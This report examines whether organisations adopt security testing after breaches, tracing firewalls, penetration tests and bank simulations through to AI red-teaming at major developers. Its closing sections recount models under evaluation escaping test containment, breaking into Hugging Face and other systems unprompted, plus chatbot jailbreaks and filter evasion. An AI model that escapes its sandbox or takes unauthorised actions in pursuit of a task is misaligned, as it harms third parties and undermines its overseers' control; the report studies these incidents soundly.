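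Bana and colleagues call security hiring substantive and the other hiring relatively symbolic, because only security staff address the cause of a breach. The distinction is rough, since a firm that faces a lawsuit needs a lawyer. Still, firms shifted towards security staff when a breach attracted heavy press coverage and many online searches, which counts against the theory that outside attention mainly produces symbolic responses. Almost all of the response came from firms in service industries, which hold more sensitive customer data, while manufacturers and other goods producers showed none.

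### Expensive breaches and breaches that outsiders discover

In *What is the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms?*, Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2018) use a simple model to argue that a firm with enough money should only repair the damage from an attack, unless the attack changes its view of the losses it faces from future attacks. They also studied attacks on listed companies from 2005 to 2014. Share prices fell by an average of 1.12% when attackers took personal financial information, but did not fall significantly otherwise. Many breaches may therefore give managers no financial reason to act.

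Hajizada and colleagues cite research which found that costlier breaches and breaches discovered by outsiders lead firms to spend more on security. The data came from the UK government's Cyber Security Breaches Survey for 2018 to 2020. Firms described their most disruptive breach of the past year and placed its cost in one of twelve bands, from less than £100 to £5 million or more. They also reported what they had done since, and could answer that they had increased security spending.

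Each step up the cost scale raised the odds of that answer by about 69% when an outsider such as a bank or a customer had discovered the breach, but by only about 12% when the firm had discovered it itself. A plausible explanation is that a firm loses confidence in its defences when it hears about a breach from a customer. The difference is less certain than the published p-value of 0.044 suggests, because the coefficient and its standard error imply a p-value of about 0.09 on the usual two-sided test. Who discovered the breach had no significant effect on its own.

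### More money, fewer new projects

Breaches can also make firms cautious. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Data Breach on IT Investment*, found that firms invested more intensively in IT after a breach but reduced new IT investments. They attribute the increase to learning from failure and the reduction to "threat rigidity", the tendency of organisations under threat to resist change. Firms that valued innovation highly cut new investments less.

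A total budget can therefore hide two opposite reactions. A deployer that behaved this way after its chatbot leaked addresses might spend more on its existing systems and cancel the next chatbot. Cancelling would reduce the risk without any testing.

Kamiya and colleagues found that attacked companies were more likely to increase their board's oversight of risk. These companies also reduced the bonus share of the chief executive's pay and replaced stock options with restricted stock, which gives executives less reason to take risks. *Learning from Digital Failures?*, a study of 8,760 listed US firms, found that breaches made firms more likely to sell unrelated subsidiaries and to change their chief technology officer. Firms that sold subsidiaries had fewer repeat breaches. Changing the technology officer made no significant difference, which suggests the change was largely symbolic.

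### Breaches at other firms

There is less evidence on how firms react to other firms' breaches. The Finnish security managers who copied others' choices of security products could have done so without knowing of any breach.

The growth among unattacked organisations in the ransomware study could be a reaction to attacks on others, but falling prices, new demands from customers or the move to working from home would explain it about as well. Bana and colleagues considered one kind of spillover, in which IT service companies hire staff because their clients have had breaches. They got similar results when they excluded the information sector, so this kind of hiring does not explain their main finding.

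A better test would leave out the victims and compare firms whose close rivals had a breach with firms whose rivals had none, to see which bought more protection in the following months. None of these researchers made that comparison, so the theory that organisations learn from each other's accidents remains plausible for computer security, but these studies hardly test it.

### Investing before a breach or after it

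Firms that have suffered attacks tend to have more security precautions, partly because some were added after the attack. Someone comparing firms at a single moment might therefore mistakenly conclude that precautions lead to attacks. Two groups of researchers have tried to separate cause from effect.

In *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, Kwon and Johnson (2014) compared the two kinds of investment at US healthcare organisations. Their sample covered 2,386 organisations, with data from 2005 to 2009, according to Temple University's *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)*. They used a hazard model, which estimates how far each factor raises or lowers the rate at which organisations suffer a security failure.

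When the analysis weights each security product by its price, each unit of proactive investment is associated with a failure rate about 4% lower, while reactive investment makes practically no difference. However, if the two estimates are independent, they differ by only about 1.7 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Kwon and Johnson corrected for organisations choosing when to invest, but no correction can fully rule out that early investors had fewer failures because they were better managed.

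Proactive investment seemed to help less when a law applied. The reduction in the failure rate for each unit of investment shrank from about 4% to about 1%. The laws may still have been useful, because they were associated with a much lower failure rate. Compulsory investment might achieve less because some hospitals adopt security measures symbolically, which limits how much they benefit (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017).

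According to Temple University's summary, investment had larger effects across a whole state than for a single organisation. One hospital's spending may therefore protect others, as in Lelarge's model of shared networks.

Waiting for incidents can also keep managers from seeing the danger. *Proactive vs. reactive investment in information security management* simulates organisations that invest in their ability to respond only when incidents become numerous, severe or costly enough. In the simulation, they build that ability late, and a self-reinforcing loop leaves their managers unaware of the risks. The same could happen with a chatbot if a shop that never examines its logs finds no leaks and so sees no reason to examine them. But the simulation's results depend on its assumptions, so they cannot show how often this happens in real organisations.

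*Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, by Gandal, Moore and colleagues, analysed 993 Israeli firms that knew of a June 2017 government directive on cybersecurity. The data came from a mandatory official survey in 2020 and 2021, which asked about 20 precautions and whether the firm had had to handle an attack in the past 12 months. In the raw data, firms with more precautions reported more incidents.

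To get around this, Gandal and colleagues used an instrumental variable, a factor that changes how many precautions a firm takes but should not otherwise affect incidents. Their instrument was whether the firm had fully implemented the directive. Their published averages allow a rough version of the calculation. The 384 firms that had fully implemented it took 15.8 precautions on average, and 42% reported an incident. The other 609 took 14.7 on average, and 49% reported an incident. If the additional 1.1 precautions account for the whole gap of 7 percentage points, each precaution prevents an incident in about 6% of firms.

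The full analysis also accounts for firms' size, industry and internet use, which make some firms more attractive to attackers. For large, high-revenue firms that use cloud services, the estimated probability of an incident is 81% with 13 precautions and 58% with 18, a drop of nearly 5 percentage points per precaution. For the riskiest firms, six basic measures, including two-factor authentication and regular updates, reduce the probability from 80% to 42%.

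The assumption about the directive is the weak point, because Gandal and colleagues interpret full implementation as a sign that a firm is vigilant, and vigilant firms may avoid incidents for reasons other than the number of precautions, such as better staff. The survey also counted attempted attacks that a firm had to handle, and a vigilant firm might notice more of them, which would make precautions look less useful than they are.

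Gandal and colleagues' findings support having precautions in place before the next attack, whatever led the firm to adopt them. A firm that suffered a breach in 2016 and followed the directive in 2018 counts as well protected in their data, even though it acted after a breach. Only Kwon and Johnson compare proactive and reactive investment directly, and their evidence is more than fifteen years old and comes from one industry. The evidence for acting early is therefore stronger than the evidence that acting after a breach is useless.

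### From firewalls to AI testing

Nobody seems to have published a comparable study of AI testing. Vanderbilt University (2013), reporting on Johnson's research, describes proactive security work as identifying weaknesses and investing in the most likely failure points, which is close to what a red team does. But the products that Kwon and Johnson priced were antivirus software, encryption, firewalls, intrusion detection, spam filters and user authentication. None of the twelve product types in Hajizada and colleagues' study is for testing either. Bana and colleagues mention penetration tests among the steps a breached firm may take, but they measured job advertisements, which miss work that a firm gives to contractors. A company that hired two engineers for two weeks of testing after a leak would probably not appear in any of these data.

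The direction of the effect probably carries over to AI. Deployers whose AI system harms customers should be more likely to start testing than similar deployers without an incident, though much testing should start without one. The size and speed of the effect are much harder to infer from security breaches. Firms under threat may prefer what they know, and a firewall is more familiar than an AI red team. But a deployer can order a single test faster than it can recruit a security analyst. Giving testers the power to stop a release changes who makes decisions, so it is more like the changes in board oversight that Kamiya and colleagues found.

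Researchers would also struggle to assemble a list of victims. A chatbot that leaks addresses may trigger a duty to notify customers, but one that promises an unauthorised refund or gives dangerous advice often will not. Researchers would then need the date of each deployer's first test, which outsiders can rarely find out. There are too few developers of the most capable models to find 102 that suffered an incident and 102 similar ones that did not, so evidence about them has to come from the histories of individual companies.

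## How earlier security measures spread

AI red-teaming is too new for anyone to know how its adoption will turn out. Older security measures have had decades to spread, and many of the documents recording this survive. The five compared here are Microsoft's programme for secure software, penetration tests for firms that handle payment cards, simulated attacks on banks, policies for outsiders who report security holes, and the encryption of web pages. For each, it helps to know when the weakness became public knowledge, when it caused notable harm, who adopted the measure first, and when the measure became general or compulsory.

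### Microsoft and the worms of 2001 to 2003

In a buffer overflow, an attacker sends a program more data than it has reserved memory for, and the excess can make the computer run the attacker's commands. The 1996 article "Smashing the Stack for Fun and Profit" made many people aware of the problem. Buffer overflows were the most common security vulnerability of the 1990s, according to *Buffer Overflows* (2015), a summary of a paper by Cowan and colleagues.

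On 18 June 2001 the security company eEye disclosed a buffer overflow in Microsoft's web-server software. Twenty-four days later a worm called Code Red began to exploit it. CAIDA, an internet-measurement group, found that the first version did very little damage because every infected machine attacked the same list of addresses. Despite this near miss, a great many owners had still not installed Microsoft's patch a week later. On 19 July a version that chose addresses at random infected more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours. *Code-Red*, by Moore, Shannon and claffy, gives an estimated cost of more than $2.6 billion for the worm and its successors.

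Microsoft reacted in steps. In October 2001, after a second worm, Nimda, it started a programme to help customers secure their systems, according to Threatpost's *Slammed And Blasted A Decade Ago, Microsoft Got Serious About Security*. On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates told all employees to choose security over new features, in a memo that The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) printed in full. Microsoft then halted work on Windows for February and March, about six months after Code Red, while it trained developers and looked for security holes. Almost three years after Code Red, it made its Security Development Lifecycle compulsory. Steve Lipner, who helped to run the effort, dates the rule to 1 July 2004 in Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft's Steve Lipner*. The lifecycle covered about 90% of the products Microsoft shipped, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Claims Security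 Win with New Development Rules*.

Microsoft's explanations of the memo differ. In 2002 a spokesman said it was not a response to any particular incident, according to CRN's *Gates Calls For New Focus On Security*. Ten years later, Microsoft's *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy* attributed the memo to Code Red, Nimda and other attacks. Gates mentioned the previous year's viruses and the terrorist attacks of September 2001, but he also warned that customers would not use Microsoft's new internet services unless they trusted them. An analyst quoted in Swoyer's *Users Enthusiastic About Microsoft Security Initiative* (2002) said users had been complaining loudly for quite some time. Because the worms did their damage on customers' machines, much of the pressure on Microsoft probably came through its customers.

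Microsoft had a Windows security team well before 2002, according to Lipner and Howard (2005) in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*. Lipner says it began with two or three people who were supposed to review all the code in Windows, a plan he now calls completely naive. Another product group had decided to do nothing but security reviews and testing until its software was good enough to release, and the Windows division copied it. In December 2001 Michael Howard briefed Gates for two hours and gave him a book he had co-written on secure programming, according to Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022). Cherry (2002), in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, counted Gates's memo as Microsoft's third security initiative in a year and thought it more likely to succeed because it came from the top. The worms seem to have done more to persuade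 executives to impose the practice on everyone than to start it.

Two more worms, Slammer and Blaster, struck in 2003, and the compulsory programme began about eleven months after Blaster. The decision could have had two causes. Lipner remembers embarrassment and upset customers, while he and Howard cite the good results of the first reviews in their paper.

Although Microsoft reacted strongly to harm, adversarial testing played only a small part in the programme. An independent team had to review each covered product before release, and for major versions this included a penetration test. But Lipner and Howard write that a test which finds many holes at that stage mainly shows that earlier work failed. Lipner considers the attempt to train ordinary developers as penetration testers one of Microsoft's biggest mistakes.

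### Card companies and yearly penetration tests

In 1993 Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema published a guide that advised administrators to break into their own systems to find security holes. Some organisations were already paying teams of testers, known as tiger teams, to do this. Most online shops had less reason to test their systems, because the banks that issued the cards bore much of the loss from stolen card numbers. In January 2000 an intruder published thousands of card numbers from the online music shop CD Universe after it refused to pay him.

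The card companies could shift the cost by contract. Visa introduced security rules in 2001, and in December 2004 the major card companies adopted a common set, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard. It required a penetration test at least once a year and after any significant change. A merchant that ignored the standard risked fines and, eventually, losing the ability to take cards. The largest merchants needed an outside assessor, while most small ones assessed themselves by questionnaire, which left more room for symbolic adoption.

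The most famous card thefts came after the standard. In June 2005 MasterCard announced that an intruder at CardSystems, a payment processor, might have had access to about 40 million card accounts. If the breach had happened a year earlier, the standard would look like a response to it.

### Simulated attacks on banks

The Bank of England's CBEST scheme comes closest to modern red-teaming. Testers use intelligence from government agencies and private companies to work out who would attack a particular financial firm and how, and then imitate those attackers. The Bank formally launched the scheme on 10 June 2014 (Bank of England, 2014). One collaborator described it as the first of its type from a central bank, according to Central Banking's *Bank of England initiative bolsters cyber defenses*.

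No cyber attack had seriously disrupted the UK financial system before CBEST, so the scheme looks like a counterexample to the idea that testing follows disaster. The Bank's own reasons mostly support this reading. Gracie (2014), in *Managing cyber risk*, the speech that launched the scheme, cites a 2013 survey in which 24% of respondents named operational risk as a concern, with cyber attacks the specific threat they mentioned most. In June 2013 the Bank's Financial Policy Committee recommended work to test and improve resilience. Supervisors first sent the main firms a questionnaire, but they also wanted to check the answers against reality. Gracie drew the lesson that "just because it has not happened, does not mean it will not" from the City of London's defences against terrorist bombs.

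But he also said that the authorities had seen attacks intended to destroy data or put systems out of action. He gave no examples, but two recent attacks fit that description. In September 2012 attackers began to overload the websites of large US banks, and in March 2013, three months before the committee's recommendation, others wiped computers at South Korean banks. *Cyber resilience* (Gracie, 2015) mentions the hacking of Sony, but that happened after CBEST's launch and cannot have caused it. CBEST was therefore proactive for British banks, though harm elsewhere probably influenced it. This fits the theory that organisations learn from other organisations' disasters, and counts against the claim that they start testing only after their own.

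Supervisors acted before the banks did. Gracie argued that one firm's resilience depends on that of other firms, and a supervisor has reason to consider losses that a single bank would ignore. Participation was voluntary, but he said the Bank would take action against firms that were inadequately prepared, so most banks probably felt some pressure to take part.

In May 2018 the European Central Bank published TIBER-EU, a similar framework that national authorities could choose to adopt. Two years earlier, in February 2016, thieves had stolen $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires the financial firms that authorities select to undergo such tests, generally at least every three years. The main reasons given in its preamble are that financial firms are interconnected and that national rules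 were inconsistent. The EU-wide requirement took effect more than ten years after CBEST was launched.

### Disclosure policies and bug bounties

A vulnerability disclosure policy states where outsiders can report a security flaw, what testing the organisation allows, and that it will not take legal action against people who follow the policy in good faith. It offers no payment, so it costs less than a bug bounty.

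Researchers began publishing security flaws on the Bugtraq mailing list in 1993, partly because software companies ignored private reports. The browser company Netscape offered a bounty for finding flaws in 1995. Google followed in 2010, Facebook in 2011 and Microsoft in 2013. The US Department of Defense ran its first bounty in 2016 and published a disclosure policy later that year. The legal news site JD Supra reported that federal agencies still had no consistent practice in November 2019, when the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) proposed an order on disclosure policies.

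CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 20-01* (2020) gave agencies 180 days to publish a vulnerability disclosure policy and two years to extend it to every system reachable from the internet. CISA justified the directive by citing everyday obstacles to reporting flaws, rather than the 2015 theft of more than 20 million people's records from the government's personnel office. It argued that people who found a flaw could not tell where to report it, received no useful reply, or feared legal action, and that some then told the public before the agency could fix it.

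The order also made it harder to adopt a policy in name only. Agencies had to add at least one system to the policy every 90 days until it covered all of them, and report each quarter how many valid vulnerabilities had stayed unfixed for more than 90 days. An agency that published a policy and ignored the reports it received would have had to disclose the backlog. Disclosure policies became widespread among federal agencies, but CISA left bug bounties, which cost more, optional and warned that payment could bring in more low-quality reports.

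### Web encryption, measured year by year

HTTPS encrypts the traffic between a browser and a website, so others on the network cannot read or alter it. Netscape created it in 1994, and online shops soon used it to protect card numbers. Most other sites did without it for about twenty years. Aertsen (2016), in *How to bring HTTPS to the masses?*, attributes this to technical complexity and poor economic incentives. In June 2013 Edward Snowden's disclosures showed how extensively governments were collecting internet traffic.

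Google (2025) reports that HTTPS carried about 30–45% of page visits in its Chrome browser in 2015 and 95–99% around 2020, with little change since. Google's *Here's to more HTTPS on the web!* (2016) reports that the share had passed half by November 2016. If adoption had followed a single S-shaped curve as steep as the rise from 2015 to 2020, the share in 2000 would have been well below 0.1%. That is hard to believe, because shops had already been encrypting their payment pages for years. Adoption probably sped up, so steady word of mouth, which would produce such a curve, is not enough to explain it.

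*The State of https Adoption on the Web*, by Kerschbaumer, Braun and colleagues, credits several changes for the spread of HTTPS. Let's Encrypt began issuing, free of charge, the certificates that sites need for HTTPS, and browser makers reserved powerful features for encrypted pages. Search engines also ranked encrypted sites higher, which presumably helped.

Government rules also helped security measures spread. In 2015 the White House told federal agencies to encrypt their public websites with HTTPS. 18F's *Tracking the U.S. government's progress on moving to HTTPS* (2017) found that executive-branch domains using HTTPS had gone from a clear minority to a clear majority, and that the government had overtaken the private sector. Agencies and companies could get the same free certificates, so the government's lead is fairly good evidence that the rule made a difference. 18F was part of the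 government it was assessing, but it published its data.

Few users turn on optional security features. In Kerschbaumer and colleagues' data from more than 140 million Firefox users, only about two million had ever switched on the mode that requires HTTPS, and about a third of those had switched it off again. Chrome has offered a similar option since 2022, and in October 2025 Google announced that it would switch this on for everyone. Decipher's *Google Chrome to Enable HTTPS Default Browsing* (2025) quotes Google as saying that, given the plateau in HTTPS adoption, "doing nothing would allow this risk to persist indefinitely".

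Google's figures count page visits, and most visits go to a few popular sites. A few large companies can therefore raise the figures while many small sites have yet to adopt the measure. A count of AI use would have the same bias, because a few developers supply models to many deployers.

### What moved the late adopters

| Measure | Weakness public | Notable harm | First adopters | General adoption or rule | Lag from weakness | Lag from harm |
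|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's secure-development programme | 1996 | July 2001 | Small teams, by 2001 | July 2004, company rule | 8 years | 3 years |
| Penetration tests for card data | 1993 | January 2000 | Early 1990s | December 2004, card companies' rule | 11 years | 5 years |
| Simulated attacks on banks | September 2012 | March 2013, abroad | UK, May 2014 | January 2025, EU law | 12 years | 12 years |
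| Disclosure policies at US agencies | 1993 | 2015 | Netscape's bounty, 1995; Defense, 2016 | September 2020, federal order | 27 years | 5 years |
| Web encryption | 1994 | June 2013 | Online shops, mid-1990s | Late 2016, half of pages | 22 years | 3 years |

Some of these dates are matters of judgment. Counting from eEye's announcement in June 2001 instead of the 1996 article shortens Microsoft's first lag from eight years to three. In every row the harm came after the weakness was public, so the lag from harm cannot be longer than the lag from publication.

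Tiger teams, Netscape's bounty and encrypted shops all came before the notable harm in their rows. The late adopters mostly moved when somebody with power over them made a rule: Microsoft's executives for its product groups, card companies for merchants, the EU for its banks, and CISA for federal agencies. For websites, a lower price and pressure from browser makers explain much of the adoption. Harm and customers' complaints clearly helped to persuade Microsoft's executives, but harm alone did not bring in the late adopters in any of the five cases.

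The rules for card data and banks are the best guides to how AI red-teaming might spread, because testers have to attack each system separately. A browser can encrypt connections by default, but no default setting can test a shop's chatbot and its links to the order database.

### How common conventional red-teaming became

A Ponemon Institute survey of organisations that already did offensive security testing (attacking their own systems) found that 64% used red-teaming in some form, as Digitalisation World's *Enterprises going on the attack* reports. The 64% is best read as an upper limit on the share among all comparable organisations. If half of them did such testing, the share that used red-teaming would be 32%.

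Nearly 70% of the companies surveyed had at least 5,000 employees, so the results mainly reflect large companies. The survey's sponsor, Bishop Fox, sells offensive security services. Tabletop exercises, in which staff usually talk through an attack without carrying one out, were a priority for 63%, so some of the reported red-teaming may not have involved an attack. Compliance with rules was a reason for 42%, and 41% named ransomware as a main threat behind their spending.

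### Disasters and selective memory

Histories like these tend to exaggerate the role of disasters. Code Red is why people still ask how Microsoft changed, while a software company that began testing carefully in 1998 and never had a famous worm would attract little such interest. Even Microsoft's early Windows security team is known mostly because Microsoft explained itself afterwards.

Outbreaks were also so frequent that almost any new security programme would have followed one. There were at least seven famous ones between March 1999 and July 2004: Melissa, ILOVEYOU, Code Red, Nimda, Slammer, Blaster and Sasser. A company that chose its starting month at random from that period would have had about an 88% chance of starting within a year after one of them. The timing of Gates's memo is therefore weak evidence of its cause, and what he and his staff wrote about their reasons deserves more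 weight. A fairer test would be to list software companies from 1999 and find out when each started security testing, whether or not a worm had attacked its products.

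## When AI companies began red-teaming, and what incidents changed

A short list of this kind can be made for AI. Microsoft, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, have all left some public evidence of when they began to attack their own systems. All five are large or well-funded developers. For each, it is possible to check whether the company started after harm occurred, and whether anyone involved named that harm as a reason.

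### How five developers started

Every company that began red-teaming after 2016 did so after some AI had misbehaved in public, so going by dates alone would make almost all of them seem to be reacting to an incident. The table therefore counts a company's start as following its own harm only if hostile users had already made that company's AI misbehave in public. Failing that, the start counts as following a commitment if the company had already promised to test or been ordered to. It counts as following another company's harm only if the people who did the early testing named that harm. Every other start counts as coming before known harm.

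| Company | Earliest date | What began | Class | Evidence that the harm was a reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 2018 | In-house AI red team | After own harm (Tay, March 2016) | None: Microsoft gives other reasons |
| Meta | 2019 | In-house AI red team | After own harm (evaded image filters, February 2019) | A press report based on interviews |
| Google | February 2022 | Published experiment by DeepMind | After another's harm (Tay) | The paper quotes Microsoft's apology |
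| OpenAI | April 2022 | Outside testers for DALL-E 2 | Before known harm | – |
| Anthropic | April 2022 | Paid workers who attacked its models | Before known harm | – |

These are the earliest dates on public record, and some of the work may have begun sooner.

Microsoft put Tay, an experimental chatbot, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Within a day users had got it to post racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft took it down. Peter Lee, the company's head of research, published an apology on 25 March (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). In the apology, *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (Microsoft, 2016), Lee wrote that the company had stress-tested Tay and prepared for many kinds of abuse, but had overlooked the particular attack that users carried out. Microsoft had no dedicated AI red team at the time.

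Microsoft founded its AI red team in 2018, 21 to 33 months after Tay, but gives other reasons for doing so. In 2023 it wrote that it set up the team as AI systems became more prevalent, and in 2025 it cited the growing range of AI safety and security risks. The team's founder, writing in SC Media, traces AI red-teaming to a group of researchers whom the rest of computer science mostly neglected. The team's early work also fits these explanations, because it focused on conventional security, whereas Tay failed because of what users persuaded it to repeat. The evidence doesn't establish that Tay led Microsoft to found the team.

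The evidence that an incident led to red-teaming is stronger for Meta. Wired reported in 2020 that in February 2019 some Instagram users had found a way to get nude pictures past the company's automatic filters by laying grids or dots over them. Engineers retrained the filter, and the users switched to other patterns. A few months later the company, then called Facebook, created an AI red team, partly because of this episode. The harm was mild by later standards, mostly extra work for human moderators.

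Tay's influence is clearer at a competitor than at Microsoft. In February 2022 DeepMind, which has the same parent company as Google, published *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, by Perez, Huang and colleagues. The paper opens with Lee's sentence about the overlooked attack, then describes how the researchers used one language model to write questions that might provoke another and collected tens of thousands of offensive replies.

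Google announced its own dedicated AI red team in July 2023, 17 months after that paper. *Why Red Teams Play a Central Role* (Fabian and Crisp, 2023) lists six kinds of attack that the team imitates, including poisoned training data and prompts that override a model's instructions. According to the interview in Help Net Security's *Google's AI Red Team* (2023), Google wanted a separate team because its ordinary red team lacked a deep knowledge of machine learning. People who can both break into systems and poison models are hard to find, so the company paired hackers with machine-learning specialists. Both Google and Microsoft thus started from security departments that already did red-teaming, as the theory of professional norms predicts.

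Google Cloud also says it red-teams AI because real attacks have so far been rare. Conventional security teams can study a long record of breaches, but Google has too few attacks on AI to learn from, so it has to imagine them.

OpenAI and Anthropic started red-teaming before they had popular products. A month before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it hired Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Kenya, to test its model for stereotypes about Africans and Muslims. He was one of about 50 outside experts, according to *From Google To Nvidia, Tech Giants Have Hired Hackers* (Shrivastava, 2023). Gollo got the model to list ways to kill a Nigerian, and OpenAI removed the response before release. Anthropic was paying workers to attack its language models by April 2022, and that August it published an analysis of 38,961 of their attacks. It did not release Claude to the public until March 2023.

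OpenAI's place in the table depends on whether a developer's own harm includes harm in its customers' products. In 2021, players of AI Dungeon, a game that another company had built on OpenAI's model GPT-3, got it to write sexual stories about children. If that counts, OpenAI also began red-teaming after harm.

Only the public exercise at DEF CON in August 2023 resulted from a promise. That May, the White House had announced that leading developers would let attendees attack their models. About 2,200 people held more than 17,000 conversations with eight models, whose makers included Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. The commitments companies made at the White House in July 2023 came after all five red-teaming efforts had begun, though they may have made the practice more regular or brought in more outsiders.

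Two of the five companies began red-teaming after harm involving their own systems, and there is evidence that the harm was a cause only at Meta. The sample is small and consists of the developers that most wanted to be seen as careful, but it is enough to refute the claim that developers begin testing only after such harm.

### Bing, Gemini and Grok

An incident cannot make a company start testing if it already tests. It can still expose what the tests missed.

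Microsoft red-teamed its new Bing chatbot before opening it to a limited group of users on 7 February 2023. In long conversations, the chatbot threatened some users and declared its love for a New York Times columnist. Microsoft said on 15 February that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model, and two days later it limited each session to five exchanges. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told the Times that such problems were impossible to discover in a laboratory. He was partly right, because thousands of users will try things that a few dozen testers will not. But testers can also hold long conversations, and the previous November a user in India had complained on Microsoft's support forum about rude answers from a trial version.

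Google added image generation to its chatbot, soon renamed Gemini, on 1 February 2024, and the feature failed on ordinary requests. Users who asked for pictures of German soldiers from 1943 received racially diverse Nazis. On 22 February Google stopped the chatbot from producing pictures of people. It explained the next day that it had tuned the system to show a range of people without allowing for requests where a range was plainly wrong. Google's own definition of adversarial testing includes innocent-looking questions, so the failure fell within it. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised staff better launch procedures, more robust evaluations and red-teaming. The company restored pictures of people at the end of August, at first for paying users.

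There is less evidence of earlier testing at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In May 2025 its chatbot Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. The company blamed an employee's unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions and promised to review such changes in future, publish the instructions and monitor the chatbot around the clock. Despite these promises, Grok praised Hitler in July, and xAI blamed another update, which had been live for 16 hours. Both failures came from changes made after the product's release, so no test before release could have caught them. xAI released its next model, Grok 4, within days of the July failure and published results of safety tests on it in August.

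Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X used Grok to turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images. X limited image generation to paying users on 9 January, and within a week it announced a block on edits that put real people in revealing clothes. By then, governments in several countries had threatened or begun action, so it is hard to tell how much of X's response was due to the harm itself.

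These companies restricted their products within days or weeks. There is much less evidence that they added new testing, and only Pichai's promise mentions red-teaming. Restrictions are quick to impose and visible to outsiders, but they fix only failures that have already happened.

### Tests that caused the harm

OpenAI and Anthropic had been doing adversarial testing for at least four years by the summer of 2026, so a lack of it does not explain what happened that July. In 2025 they ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models, in what OpenAI called a first-of-its-kind exercise. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* and a similar account by Anthropic describe tests by government institutes in the United States and Britain. In November 2025 OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* gave the company's reasons for inviting outside assessors,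 which include protecting against blind spots.

The tests themselves caused the damage. To find out how well a model can hack, testers need to give it tools and a realistic target, and they usually switch off the safeguards that would make it refuse. Safety then depends on how well the test environment contains the model.

From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI models undergoing such an evaluation got past the controls that isolated them from the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a highly capable research model that the company used only internally. Nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said the models acted "in pursuit of solving the evaluation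 problem".

OpenAI did not immediately know that its own models were responsible for the attack. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), its staff found out when they asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July.

The behaviour behind the attack had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed, or failed to act on, several signs that models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. These were near misses in the sense that March, Sproull and Tamuz described, but OpenAI did not tighten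 its containment enough in response.

OpenAI did not act on every warning, but it did act on another one without waiting for a disaster. During limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, the company saw failures that its pre-deployment evaluations had missed, so it suspended access and wrote new evaluations, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

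On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models were deliberately running without cyber safeguards and reached the internet because somebody had misconfigured an outside tester's environment. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported a further incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Stronger isolation from the internet would have stopped the three earlier breaches, but the institute had given the model internet access on purpose and was relying on it to stay within its task.

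Economic models of security spending usually treat a test as something that costs money and reduces risk, but these incidents show that a test can also cause losses. For the shop with $10 million at stake, spending $41,000 produced a net gain of about $17,000 when the probability of a leak was 2%. A 1-in-600 chance of the test itself causing the same $10 million loss would cancel that gain. Hugging Face had no say in OpenAI's evaluation and bore part of the damage. A developer that counts only its own losses therefore has too little reason to contain its tests well. Most deployers face far less danger of this kind. Two engineers who put trick questions to a shop's chatbot are unlikely to break into another company, unless the chatbot can run code or act on outside systems.

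### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

Both companies were already testing, so the table counts the days until each change in how they tested. The count starts at the end of the attack on 13 July for OpenAI, and on 23 July for Anthropic, when it halted cyber evaluations by outside testers. Anthropic's true lags are longer, because the affected tests went back to April.

| Company | Step | Date in 2026 | Days |
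|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Discloses its role | 21 July | 8 |
| OpenAI | Announces a pause in some training | 18 August | 36 |
| OpenAI | Publishes a plan for containment and monitoring | 26 August | 44 |
| OpenAI | Pledges to embed outside evaluators | 12 September | 61 |
| OpenAI | Signs agreements with four assessors | 16 November | 126 |
| Anthropic | Discloses three breaches | 30 July | 7 |
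| Anthropic | Announces new safeguards and the return of outside cyber tests | 31 August | 39 |
| Anthropic | Pledges to embed outside evaluators | 12 September | 51 |
| Anthropic | Announces employee-like access for one evaluator | 15 October | 84 |

The pause OpenAI announced on 18 August applied to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for models it meant to release. It lasted two weeks. OpenAI described the pause as something it had already done, so the delay was at most 36 days.

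Most of the changes OpenAI then planned concerned containment. The plan in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* covers tighter network access, confined code execution, better alerts, monitoring of the models' written reasoning and a central incident team. It also includes regular automated security tests and more auditing of how models behave. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards in its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. Its research environment lacked those safeguards, so part of the fix was to extend existing practice to that environment.

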